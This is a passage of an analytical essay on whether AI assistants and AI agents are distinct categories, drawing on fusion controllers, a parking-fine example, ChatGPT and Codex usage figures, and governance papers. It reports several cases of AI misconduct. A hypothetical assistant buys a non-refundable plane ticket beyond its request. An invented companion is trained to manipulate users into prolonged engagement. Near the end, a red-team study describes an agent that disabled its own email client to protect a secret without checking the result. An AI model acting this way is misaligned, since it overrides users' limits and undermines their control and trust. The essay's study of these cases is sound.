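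Feng and colleagues define a user broadly enough that the chatbot counts as the medical agent's user. They also allow that the medical agent might ask the chatbot to clarify a question. If the two programs exchanged messages in English, the medical agent would have a natural-language interface with its user. One could perhaps then call it the chatbot's assistant, though that would stretch the term well beyond a system that helps a person. But an agent doesn't have to converse, whoever counts as its user. If the messages consist only of codes, the medical agent doesn't converse in ordinary language with anyone, yet it can still search, compare results and decide what to check next.

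### Communicating with other software

Wooldridge and Jennings require an agent to have social ability. This would exclude AlphaGo, and probably the fusion controller, unless sending commands to a power supply counts as communication. But a system can meet this requirement by communicating only with other software.

The restocking program could do this by sending a supplier's program a product code, a quantity and a delivery date, and receiving a price in return. The two programs could even negotiate by exchanging offers. They would be communicating, but a person couldn't ask either one a question in English. Even under this strict definition, some agents don't converse in ordinary language. A shorter definition of Wooldridge's from 1999, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, requires only that a computer system can act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives, and doesn't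 mention communication.

### Telling a car where to go

The driving software in a driverless taxi doesn't by itself meet either definition of an assistant, because it doesn't need to reply to the passenger or clarify the request. The passenger gives it a destination, much as a diner asks the booking system for a table, but this doesn't require a conversation. The passenger can choose a point on a map, just as someone in a lift presses the button for the fifth floor.

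Waymo has since added a conversational system to some of its cars. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes Gemini as an in-car assistant that passengers can ask to change the temperature, find a coffee shop or explain the history of a monument. Electrek (2026) reports that passengers can have a full voice conversation with it and aren't limited to a fixed list of commands. Gemini operates independently of the software that drives the car, which doesn't converse. Passengers can ask Gemini to pull over, but *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that it can't control the car's movement or route and has no access to real-time driving data.

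Even if the whole car is counted as a single system, the conversation has very little influence on the journey. Asking the car to pull over is more like pressing the stop button on a bus than discussing a route. The whole car would more plausibly count as an assistant if a passenger could mention needing to buy flowers on the way, and the car could suggest a florist, ask whether a ten-minute delay was acceptable and change its route.

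### What a language interface adds

The florist example involves an open-ended request, but agents without a language interface usually accept only the kinds of request their designers planned for. Degrave and colleagues adjusted the reward function and produced a new control policy for each type of experiment. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible controller, trained for EAST, a Chinese tokamak, and tested in simulation. An operator can give this controller new targets without retraining it, but only as numbers and only for certain quantities, such as a current between 200 and 350 kA.

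This works well for an operator who knows exactly which numbers to enter, but the operator can't enter "keep the plasma as steady as you can, and don't worry too much about its shape". A language interface can accept that request, though some part of the system still has to translate the words into targets, and it might do so badly. For example, what counts as steady could depend on the experiment.

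A language interface also lets a system ask for clarification, which can help even when a request is precise. Adishchev and colleagues ran their controller on 1,024 sets of targets. In 86% of cases, it managed to move the plasma off the inner wall and into the required type of configuration, but it managed this in only 59% of cases with a target current above 300 kA. From the results, they derived an approximate rule. The controller is likely to succeed if the plasma's minor radius, which is roughly half the thickness of the ring, satisfies this condition:

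minor radius in cm > 0.20448 × current in kA − 37.83

Suppose an operator asks for a current of 340 kA and a minor radius of 28 cm. The rule gives a minimum radius of 0.20448 × 340 − 37.83, or about 31.7 cm, so the plasma is too thin for that current and the attempt will probably fail. The controller can't point this out and pursues the targets anyway. A conversational system with access to the rule could ask whether the operator would rather increase the minor radius to at least 32 cm or reduce the current to about 320 kA. A display could also show a warning, but the operator couldn't reply that the radius matters more because of a measurement planned for the afternoon.

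The fusion controller also requires specialist knowledge of a kind that Gabriel and colleagues note a language interface can make unnecessary. An operator has to know what quantities such as elongation mean and which values are sensible. Putting preferences into numbers can be difficult even with expert help. Luo and colleagues were willing to let the cooling system break some limits slightly, but found it very hard to get specific values for how heavily to penalise each violation. A building manager might find it easier to explain that the shops can get a little warm for half an hour but the clinic can't.

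These benefits concern how people tell an agent what they want, and wouldn't necessarily make it better at controlling a machine. The TCV controller has a tenth of a millisecond for each action, which leaves no time for conversation. But engineers could connect a language model to it that discussed the experiment with an operator and turned the operator's wishes into targets. The controller would still read the same kinds of measurements and set the same coils, but the combined system might be an assistant.

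## Assistants that are not agents

Unlike the fusion controller, which acts on a machine but can't discuss it, a talk-only assistant converses and leaves every action outside the conversation to the user. It may remember its user and fill a role such as tutor, adviser or companion. Such a system can meet the Ada definition, which doesn't require an assistant to act, so if talk-only assistants aren't agents, some assistants are not agents.

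ChatGPT fills all three of these roles. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzed one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and mid-2025. Language models sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher read them. About 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. The most common topic was practical guidance, which includes tutoring and any other advice that adapts to the person, such as a training plan that suits a runner's goals and fitness, which the runner then carries out. The figure for relationships covers only adults who use ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how much people confide in dedicated companion apps.

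ChatGPT can do more than it once could. As of December 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, it has a Chat mode for questions, searches and quick conversational help, and a Work mode, which OpenAI calls an agent. Chat is much closer than Work to an assistant that only talks, although it can also search the web.

Not everyone accepts that companions and tutors fall outside the category of agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list companions, as well as tutors such as Snorkl, among the forms that AI agents could take. Following one request through several systems helps show what is in dispute.

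### One parking fine, four systems

Suppose a British driver finds a £120 penalty charge notice from the local council on the windscreen. The driver photographs the parking sign, which a branch had hidden. Ten days later, the driver asks an AI system for help contesting the fine.

According to the government's guide, *Challenging a ticket*, the driver has 28 days to make an informal challenge. Someone who challenges within 14 days and loses may have to pay only half, in this case £60, and this driver has four days left to meet that deadline. If the council rejects the informal challenge, it sends a "notice to owner", and the driver has 28 days to make a formal challenge with reasons and evidence. If that fails too, the driver has another 28 days to pay or appeal to an independent tribunal. A driver who does neither gets a late penalty.

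A text-only chatbot can explain these stages and draft a letter. Its only information about the case is what the driver types, so if the driver gives the wrong date for the notice, the chatbot will get the deadline wrong. The driver sends the letter, attaches the photograph and waits for the council. If the council says no, the chatbot does nothing more until the driver returns and describes the rejection.

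A chatbot with memory might recall that the driver delivers parcels for a living and ask whether the van was being unloaded at the time, which could be another ground for the challenge. It would also remember the first letter when the driver returned with the rejection. Memory makes the help more personal and consistent, but the chatbot still can't send anything or find out by itself that the council has replied.

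Web search makes a bigger difference, because the system can look up the council's rules and then search for another document they mention. It chooses each search based on the last result, so its actions affect what it perceives next. Gabriel and colleagues would count these searches as actions. However, the searches don't change the fine, and the driver still has to submit the challenge.

The fourth system fills in the council's form, attaches the photograph, asks the driver for approval and submits the challenge. It then checks the driver's email for a reply. If the council rejects the challenge, the system drafts the formal challenge before the new deadline. If that fails too, it asks whether the driver would rather pay or go to the tribunal. It can't read a notice that comes by post until the driver photographs it, but an agent doesn't have to perceive everything.

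| System | What it perceives | How it acts | How long it pursues the goal | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only chat | The driver's messages | Replies | For one reply at a time | What to write |
| Chat with memory | The driver's messages and notes from earlier conversations | Replies | For one reply at a time, but it can build on earlier ones | What to write |
| Chat with web search | The driver's messages and web pages | Replies and searches | Until it has an answer | What to write, what to search for and when to stop |
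| System that files and follows up | All of these, plus the form and incoming email | Replies, searches and submits the challenge | Until the dispute ends or the driver stops it | All of these, plus each next step within the driver's limits |

The fourth system clearly meets all the conditions for being an agent. The web-search system is a borderline case on which sources disagree. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, such as calling external software, so a system that runs web searches would probably qualify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter criteria for the agents it catalogues. A system had to have write access to a computer, meaning it could change things on it, and "merely conversing with users" wasn't enough. The index treats web search in a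 chatbot as mainly a way of retrieving and summarising information.

The two text-only systems look like assistants that are not agents. Whether they really are depends on whether a reply counts as an action.

### The argument that every chatbot is an agent

The case for counting even the text-only chatbot as an agent uses the same conditions as the rest of this comparison:

1. A chatbot receives messages from its user and can change what the user thinks, so the user is part of its environment.
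2. The user's messages are therefore percepts.
3. The chatbot's replies are actions, because they change what people believe and do. If it tells the driver that the challenge will probably succeed, the driver may contest the fine instead of paying it.
4. Training gives the chatbot an aim, because developers reward some replies more than others.
5. Nobody dictates the replies word by word, so the chatbot acts without step-by-step direction.
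6. A chatbot therefore perceives and acts on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way, which makes it an agent.

The third premise has a lot of support. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the chat-only ChatGPT-3.5 a score above zero for efficacy because its replies could influence people. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss philosophical theories that identify beliefs and desires by how a being is disposed to act, and they count verbal behaviour as acting. Replies can also have serious effects. In one of Smakman's hypothetical cases, a companion gradually reinforces an ideology until its user's political views become more intolerant. In another, a legal adviser gives wrong advice about a benefits claim, and the client loses income even though the adviser never contacted the benefits office.

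Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, support the fourth premise. They compare training chatbots on users' likes and dislikes to how social media companies tune their feeds, and conclude that developers gradually train chatbots to maximise positive user engagement. The classic definition of an agent is something that acts to achieve goals, and they write that chatbots "are already, by this definition, agents". They add that more recent definitions of agentic AI separate this kind of interaction from more autonomous systems.

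The aim may not be engagement. People can rate an answer highly without wanting a longer conversation, and the best reply to the driver might settle the matter in one message. But the argument requires only some aim, and "produce replies that people rate highly" would be enough.

The argument doesn't quite cover every chatbot. ELIZA, the 1960s program, had no training, so the fourth premise doesn't apply to it. A defender could say that its programmer gave it an aim instead, but that sets a very low standard for having an aim. The argument is strongest for trained chatbots that run on language models, which are the products that matter most here.

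### The comparison with a thermostat

One reply is that a thermostat would also be an agent by this reasoning, so calling a chatbot an agent would convey almost no information about it.

This is a fair complaint about a very broad definition, but it doesn't show that chatbots fall outside a better one. A defender of the argument can set a threshold that excludes the thermostat but includes the chatbot, perhaps Bennett's unity condition, which the thermostat fails. Suppose a chatbot tutor explains fractions with slices of pizza, switches to a number line when the pupil is confused, and then asks the pupil to explain the idea back. These replies have little in common except that each helps the pupil understand, and no single rule explains them in the way that one explains the thermostat's switching.

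The comparison therefore shows only that the argument requires a stricter definition of having a goal than "producing outputs that someone prefers". It doesn't settle whether the tutor is an agent.

### Answering one turn at a time

A more demanding account could require the system to keep pursuing a goal. The definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare include one by Shavit and colleagues (2023), in which an agentic system's actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. The text-only chatbot seems to fail this condition, because it stops after drafting the driver's letter and won't check whether the driver sent it.

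Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini trace this limit to language models themselves, which can't carry out long-term plans alone. A language agent, in their terms, combines a language model with stored notes of its observations, goals and plans. Their main example is a group of simulated characters in a virtual town called Smallville. One character's starting description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character went round the town inviting the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party.

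That example supports the reply but also shows a weakness in it. The character pursued its goal largely through conversations, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little would unify them without the party. So a system can pursue a goal over time by talking, if something connects the conversations.

A system can also be an agent while working in separate turns, as long as its steps fit together in pursuit of an outcome. The fusion controller sets its voltages one step at a time, and the parking system that files the appeal may do nothing for three weeks while it waits for the council.

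For this reason, the reply works poorly for an AI companion that a company builds to prolong use. Its developers might reward it for every extra day a user returns. It would then learn to end messages with questions and leave stories unfinished at bedtime. It would also keep notes on each user, so when one person tired of the questions, it would send jokes instead. Although it would write each message in a few seconds, the messages together would serve an aim that lasts for months.

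Kenton and colleagues' test is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If the companion stopped asking questions once they began to drive a user away, it would be adapting in this way. If it had no notes and kept asking everyone the same questions until the developers retrained it, the adaptation would come from the training process, and the companion on its own would look more like the thermostat.

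This companion is an invented example. Benthall and Clark report no experiment on companions, though their passing comparison with social media makes it plausible that developers could train such a system. Determining whether a real product works this way would require evidence about its training and behaviour, not just its description as a companion.

### Influence through the user's decision

Another reply is that words do have effects, but influencing someone's decision is different from acting directly. The driver reads the draft letter and can correct it, ignore it or pay the fine. The system that files the appeal can change the driver's position with the council without the driver having to send anything. Staufer and colleagues similarly write that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their outputs, for example by running malicious code that a model has written, whereas an agent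 can cause harm directly, for example by hacking a website.

The distinction is useful, but a "direct" result can still depend on a person's decision. An appeal is a message, and it works only if a council official decides to cancel the fine. The two parking systems differ in whether the user must decide to take something out of the conversation, as with the text-only chatbot, or the system can send it out without that decision.

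This reply is too strict as a general account of agency, because people often act by influencing the decisions of others. A fraudster who talks a victim into transferring money has done something to the victim, even though the victim made the transfer. The influence counts as the fraudster's action because the fraudster chose the words to get the money. If a system likewise chose its words to bring about a particular decision, someone else making the decision wouldn't show that the system had done nothing.

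The companion built to prolong use is again the difficult case. Its goal is to keep the user talking, which happens within the conversation and doesn't require the user to do anything elsewhere. Because the goal is the user's choice to continue, that choice is not a barrier to reaching it.

These replies allow that some talk-only systems may be agents and that some assistants may not be. The text-only parking adviser answers the request in front of it, keeps no plan and leaves every later step to the driver. It could be called an agent only if giving a single helpful answer counted as pursuing a goal, and that would remove much of the difference between agents and other programs that give useful output. The companion that adjusts its conversation over months to keep a user is better described as an agent that acts by talking. So is a tutor that plans a term of lessons and revises the plan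 as its pupil improves, but not one that only answers homework questions, even if it remembers the pupil's name and favourite subject.

Being a tutor or companion doesn't determine whether a system is an agent, and neither does having a memory. A memory that only personalizes replies does little to make a system an agent, but one that stores a plan and affects later steps can turn a series of separate answers into the pursuit of a goal.

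### Switching from chat to action

The driver could try both kinds of help in ChatGPT. In Chat, the request would normally produce advice and a letter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), which announced the Work mode in July, describes an agent that breaks a project into steps and can work on it for hours. Work can use apps the user connects and act across web pages in a browser.

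The user can turn on these abilities separately, and each one affects a different condition of agency. Connecting an email account lets the product read the council's reply without the driver pasting it in. Browser access lets it try to fill in the council's form. A scheduled or event-triggered task lets it continue without a new request, and OpenAI lists a new Gmail message among the events that can start such a task. Without any of these abilities, the product would be little more than a chatbot that drafts longer documents, but all three together bring it close to the system that files the appeal and follows it up.

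The model does not have to change either. On some plans, users can select GPT-6 Sol in Work, and the same model runs the standard GPT-6 option in Chat. In Work, the system also has connections and permission to use them.

Users can discuss a task with Work by voice on the web or a phone, but if an action needs approval, they have to approve it with the on-screen controls. The conversation can continue while Work carries out the task, so users can still change direction or answer questions.

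A single chat window can make the change harder to see. Staufer and colleagues use Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. They found that one chat interface could range from answering questions at level 1 to acting on websites at level 4, and they warn that users may not realise when a request will have real consequences. A labelled switch between Chat and Work should make this clearer, but the boundary isn't exact because Chat can still search the web.

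Whether ChatGPT is an agent therefore depends on the mode it is running in, the tools it can use and the permissions it has.

### What people do with these systems

Products that can use external tools often respond without them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the week before 11 June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns (a turn is one request and the system's response) used at least one external tool, compared with 60.3% of Codex turns.

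Tool use is only a rough sign of agency, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. A single search to answer a factual question counts as a tool call, while some agentic work needs very few tool calls. The figures also come from the month before Work launched. Still, they show that a product's label is a poor guide to whether it acts as an agent in a particular exchange, because people sometimes just chat with Codex and sometimes get ChatGPT to use tools.

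Chatterji and colleagues instead classified messages by what users wanted. They labelled 49% "asking", in which the user seeks information or advice, 40% "doing", in which the user wants a piece of work, and 11% "expressing", in which the user shares views or feelings without wanting anything done. The 40% is not a measure of agency, because "doing" describes the output that the user wants. The driver's request for a letter would be "doing", even though the driver still had to send it. Among work-related messages, 56% were "doing", and nearly three-quarters of those were writing tasks.

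That study ended in 2025, but the pattern was still visible a year later. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, and that "asking" was still the largest category outside work. By then, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT.

Whether agents or conversational systems dominate depends on whether one counts users or output. Johnston and colleagues compared three groups of people who used ChatGPT or Codex. They measured how many people used Codex and how much of the two systems' output it produced, counted in tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write.

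| Group | Share who used Codex in the previous 28 days | Codex's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| People with individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own workers | Almost all | 99.8% |

Very few individuals used the agent, but those who did used it intensively. Most people in organisations didn't use it either, yet it produced most of the text there. The amount of text doesn't measure value or effects on the world, since an agent may write thousands of lines of code to do one job. OpenAI's staff are also far from typical, because they know the technology well and can use it without limits.

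Staufer and colleagues' index can't show how common talk-only assistants are, because its criteria exclude them. From 95 candidates, the researchers selected 30 widely used agents that were available by the end of 2025. Each agent had to have write access, make at least three tool calls on its own, and be able to work from a general description of a task. The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, using public documents and developers' comments, but did not test how the agents behaved.

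Twelve of the 30 agents were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser, and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. Although they were counted as agents, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT usually carried out one set of actions and then waited for the user's next message. Chat-based products typically operated at autonomy levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Some browser agents gave the user no easy way to intervene before they had finished.

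Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works between messages. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most difficult tasks as on the simplest ones. A short turn followed by a question is therefore normal for an agent, which is another reason not to treat turn-taking as the mark of a chatbot.

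Anthropic also used Claude to estimate the risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, of 998,481 tool calls that its customers' systems had made. The researchers saw the calls one at a time, so they couldn't follow a whole task or see every check customers had in place. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Restaurant reservations scored low on autonomy, at 3 to 4, while a group of cryptocurrency trades averaged 7.7. The restaurant-booking system is clearly an agent, but in practice it may act under fairly close direction.

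Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, and submitting the driver's challenge to the council would probably count too. The text-only chatbot could write the same words, but the driver could still delete them.

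## Rival accounts of how the two categories relate

The fusion controller suggests that some agents aren't assistants, and the text-only parking adviser suggests that some assistants aren't agents. Not all researchers and companies divide the categories this way. They have offered at least five accounts of how the two relate, and the same product often falls into different categories under different accounts.

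### Assistants as a kind of agent

Gabriel and colleagues write that assistants are distinguished from other AI technologies by their agency and their social orientation, which means that they converse with their users. Assistants would then be a kind of agent, just as a taxi is a car that provides a particular service. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) likewise describes agents that increasingly serve as personal assistants and virtual co-workers, which suggests that "assistant" is a role an agent can take on.

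This account explains why assistants can go wrong in the same ways as agents. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an assistant to buy the supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. One precaution would be to require the user's approval before any purchase. That works for agents in general, so if assistants are agents, it applies to them without a separate argument.

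However, assistants are agents on this account because Gabriel and colleagues wrote agency into their definition, which can't show that the products people call assistants are agents. A companion chatbot that only talks must either count as an agent or not count as an assistant. Gabriel and colleagues could accept either answer, but excluding the companion would work against their aim of grouping systems that raise similar ethical questions, since their chapters on anthropomorphism and on relationships with users discuss effects that it could easily have.

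### Overlapping categories

The Ada Lovelace Institute's definition and examples imply that assistants and agents overlap, though the institute doesn't say how the two categories relate. Its definition requires conversation but not action, and its examples range from web browsing and administrative support to therapy and companionship. An assistant that fills in web forms is an agent, but a companion that only talks may not be. Smakman introduces advanced AI assistants as a new class of chatbot, so the institute seems to treat conversation as the basis of the category and action as optional.

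Smakman's hypothetical cases show why somemight prefer a category that isn't limited to systems that act. The users of the personal assistant and the legal adviser both lose money because they trusted an assistant, though only the personal assistant handled any money itself. A narrower category would cover only the personal assistant, even though the two users have very similar complaints.

We learn little about either category from knowing that they overlap, though, just as we learn little about cars or red things from knowing that some cars are red. The account also depends on denying that giving replies is enough to make a companion an agent. If it were enough, the overlap might turn into the relation that Gabriel and colleagues describe. The institute could still keep its definition, which doesn't mention agents.

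### Reactive assistants and proactive agents

Companies that sell AI often distinguish assistants from agents by initiative. In *AI agents vs. AI assistants*, an article for IBM, Hu, Downie and Finio (2025) describe AI assistants as reactive and AI agents as proactive. They compare the first to a film star's assistant, who books dinner or collects the dry cleaning when asked, and the second to the star's agent, who keeps looking for opportunities day and night without being prompted. Salesforce similarly writes in *What is an AI Assistant?* that an assistant typically needs a direct command for each task, while an agent can plan and carry out a multi-step goal with less human intervention. Both companies sell agents, so these pages are better evidence of how the industry uses the words than of how the systems differ.

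The contrast describes something users notice, since typing an instruction for every step takes much more work than stating a goal and leaving the system to pursue it. But "initiative" can mean either starting a task without a request or deciding what to do next once the task has started, and a system can do one without the other.

An AI agent can wait for a request and still act autonomously, because its autonomy depends on who chooses the steps, not on who starts the work. Suppose a developer tells an idle coding agent that a company's invoices show the wrong date. Without further direction from the developer, the agent searches the code, reproduces the error, finds two files that handle time zones differently, changes one of them and runs the tests. Three tests fail, so it undoes the change and edits the other file instead.

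Suppose a reminder service messages its user at eight every morning about taking a tablet. The service sends each message without being asked that morning, but it has very little autonomy, because it sends the same words at the same time even if the user has already taken the tablet.

The companies don't use "agent" to mean a system that starts unprompted. If they did, the reminder service would be an agent and the coding agent would be an assistant. Hu and colleagues list code-generation tools among the uses of agents and accept that an agent begins with "an initial kickoff prompt". Shavit and colleagues define the user as whoever starts the system and gives it its goals. After talking to firms, the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, warns that authority can become unclear as agents keep working after an initial prompt.

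Hu and colleagues' banking example has the opposite problem. It contrasts assistants that only send fraud alerts with agents that block suspicious transactions. A customer doesn't request a fraud alert, so the assistant sends it unprompted. The agent differs by acting on the fraud. The article is also inconsistent about tools, since it describes an assistant using a spreadsheet but later states that assistants don't use external tools.

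Initiative still matters over longer periods. A coding agent with a standing instruction to keep a website running has to notice faults and decide which ones deserve attention. In the invoice example, the developer did both. Over a month, the agent would make more of the decisions, but only because someone had given it a broader request.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents it studied start tasks by themselves. The agents were built with OpenClaw, software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. By default, a timer prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. Users can also schedule jobs, such as a briefing at seven each morning. The system appears to take the initiative because a clock, rather than a person, sends the prompt.

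In the study, people started most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used the timer or scheduled jobs to pursue a goal on their own, even when told to act autonomously, and usually asked for detailed instructions. Software faults may partly explain this, because scheduled tasks often failed to run. Once asked to do something, though, an agent could sometimes carry out many steps itself. Setting up email generally took considerable human help, but in one case an agent researched providers, found the right tools, corrected its own wrong assumptions and worked through fixes over several hours.

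Older research doesn't support the contrast either. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a report by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert on an Oxford symposium, notes that Wooldridge and Jennings expected an agent to be both reactive and proactive. Wooldridge and Jennings didn't use "reactive" to mean waiting for a user, so their definition doesn't directly contradict the companies, but it does make "reactive" a poor label for systems that aren't agents.

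Salesforce's wording fits these examples better than IBM's because it is about how much a system does with one command, which varies continuously from a single search to a month of work.

### A difference of degree

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, asked what leads researchers to call one system more "agentic" than another. They found three groups of factors in existing definitions:

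- **Environment and goals:** the system pursues complex goals in complex surroundings, without instructions on how to reach them.
- **Interface and supervision:** people can instruct it in ordinary language, and it then acts for them with little supervision.
- **Design:** it plans, uses tools or lets a language model decide which step the program runs next.

They agree with the many researchers who treat agency as a spectrum. Shavit and colleagues also found no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4, and treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree rather than a category.

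Products often change in small steps, which favours this view. A chatbot may gain web search one month, a calendar the next and then permission to make purchases, and it would be odd to say that one of these updates created an agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes early projects that turned chatbots into agents by adding fairly simple software around a language model. The results were unreliable, but they suggested that the gap between generating text and taking actions might be smaller than people had assumed.

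Systems can also be easier to rank than to classify. Toner and colleagues rank a chatbot that advises a hacker below a system that wins a staged hacking contest by itself, and rank both below one that carries out a real intrusion. People could accept that order while disagreeing about which of the three are agents.

However, the scale measures only agency. Neither Kapoor and colleagues nor Shavit and colleagues use "assistant" to name its lower end. Toner and colleagues do place a personal assistant below an AI that manages a factory, and the factory manager below an AI that runs a whole company. But giving the factory manager less autonomy would not necessarily make it help any particular user or converse with anyone.

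Kapoor and colleagues' list brings the two categories closer together by including instruction in ordinary language as a factor. That factor seems out of place in a measure of agency. A driverless car doesn't drive more independently when its passenger says the address aloud than when the passenger chooses it on a map.

The scale doesn't define what makes something an assistant, so it is compatible with other accounts. Someone could hold that all assistants are agents, or that only some are, and still grade how much agency each one has.

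### "Agent" as a diluted term

Bent argues that "agent" has too many meanings to be useful until researchers redefine it. Two papers at one AI conference had the word in their titles, but one described language models working in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other described agents that learned to play hide-and-seek by trial and error. A benchmark for one kind of agent may be useless for the other, and policymakers may adopt whichever definition they find first. Bent quotes Wooldridge and Jennings, who warned as early as 1995 that "agent" might become "a noise term".

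Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

- **Impact:** the system can change its environment in ways that are meaningful, lasting and measurable.
- **Goal-directed behaviour:** it pursues objectives through planning with several steps, and adapts them to its environment.
- **State awareness:** it keeps an updated picture of its environment, which influences its decisions and persists between interactions.

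Bent then grades systems that pass as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions. Simple chatbots fail because they mostly react to messages. An assistant that manages a calendar, plans travel and makes phone calls passes. Bent rates it threshold on learning and intermediate on the other four dimensions. A robot vacuum cleaner also passes, although it doesn't improve with experience.

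Bent considers the objection that a loose definition encourages new ideas, and replies that the confusion now outweighs the benefit of that freedom. Researchers wouldn't all have to adopt the framework at once, since those who found it useful could start by stating which dimensions they were studying.

The new criteria also use vague words. Language models with tools might qualify if their impact is "genuine", and many recommenders fail because they lack "true" goal-directed behaviour. Bent gives no way to measure either and leaves this to future research. The state requirement may exclude too much, since a controller that set a machine's voltages using only the latest readings would fail, however well it controlled the machine.

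Redefining "agent" would clarify only half of the comparison, because people use "assistant" just as loosely and Bent doesn't define it.

### Six systems under four accounts

The table applies the other four accounts to six systems. The entries are based on the assumption that the driverless car takes its destination from a map, the companion only replies to messages, and the customer-service bot converses with customers and decides whether to refund them. The travel assistant runs on a foundation model, remembers its user's preferences and plans whole trips. Because the Ada Lovelace Institute doesn't define "agent", the overlap column uses the usual conditions for agency. Most entries are inferred from the accounts rather than stated in them.

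| System | Assistants are a kind of agent | The categories overlap | Assistants react, agents take initiative | Degree of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Neither: it follows a fixed rule | Not an assistant; an agent only on a broad definition | By who starts: agent. By who plans: neither | Very low |
| Driverless car | Agent only | Agent only | By who starts: neither. By who plans: agent | High, but for one kind of task |
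| Recommender | Agent only | Agent only | By who starts: agent. By who plans: usually neither | Low to moderate: little supervision, few kinds of action |
| Talk-only companion | Disputed: depends on whether replies are actions and company is assistance | Assistant; also an agent if replies are enough | Assistant | Low |
| Customer-service bot that issues refunds | Both | Agent; also an assistant if it personalises enough | By who starts: assistant. By who plans: agent | Moderate |
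| Personal assistant that books travel | Both | Both | By who starts: assistant. By who plans: agent | Moderate |

Published work supports some of the degrees. Participants in the symposium that Simon and colleagues describe put thermostats near one end of the spectrum and driverless cars much further along it. Toner and colleagues call a personal assistant that books flights moderately agentic. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assigns relatively little agency to systems that only help people decide or that produce outputs without acting in the world, a group that would include the companion.

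The industry contrast gives a single answer only for the companion. The answer in every other row depends on whether "initiative" means starting the work or planning it.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to imagine that both sides have a complete description of the system, including what it perceives, what it can change, what it stores and who approves its actions. If they would still disagree, their disagreement is about what the terms mean.

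The thermostat is the simplest case. How it works is well understood, so whether it is an agent depends on how the word is defined. Kapoor and colleagues note that it qualifies under the traditional definition, but that people now use the word more narrowly.

Disagreements about the refund bot could easily be factual. The bot might apply a fixed rule, such as refunding any order that arrives more than five days late, or it might read the complaint, check the delivery record and weigh the evidence. A customer couldn't tell which from the message approving the refund, but the company could find out from the software. People who agreed on how the bot works might still disagree about whether using the customer's order history is enough personalisation for the Ada definition, but that disagreement would be about words.

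The AI companion raises both a factual question and a question of definition. Its developers' records could show whether it keeps notes on its users and changes its approach to make them stay longer. Whether changing someone's mind counts as acting on an environment depends on how those terms are defined, so records can't settle it.

The sources similarly disagree about whether recommenders are AI agents. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) counts them as agents if they take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. Bent counts only some of them. Whether a particular recommender stores information about its users is a factual question, but how much planning a goal requires depends on the definition.

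A factual claim can also turn into a claim about the meaning of a word during an argument. Hu and colleagues write that AI assistants "require continuous user input". OpenClaw looks like a counterexample, because its developers call it a "personal AI assistant" and it can check for work every half hour without being asked. Someone could defend the claim by saying that OpenClaw is really an agent. But that defence makes needing continuous input part of the definition of "assistant", so the claim is no longer about the products sold under that name.

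In one passage, DRCF's paper contrasts agents with assistants, saying that agents "do not merely assist". According to Digital Watch's summary, *The future of agentic AI*, the paper also uses "assistant" for one of several tiers of agent, alongside "operator", "collaborator" and "autonomous actor". A customer-support tool on the assistant tier would therefore be an agent under the tier system, but perhaps not under the earlier contrast.

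A disagreement about definitions can still be worthwhile, because a definition that suits research on emotional dependence may not suit research on unauthorised purchases.

### Studying agents without settling the boundary

Shapira and colleagues say they don't try to resolve where advanced assistants end and autonomous agents begin. They use a working definition of an AI agent as something powered by a language model that can plan and act towards goals over multiple iterations, and then describe their systems in detail. Each system ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with persistent storage, messaging and the ability to run commands. Other people could talk to it, but only its owner could change its permissions.

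Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the systems fail. In one case, an agent with no tool for deleting an email disabled its whole email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The finding would be the same if the paper had called the system an assistant, because it depends on what the system could do and did.

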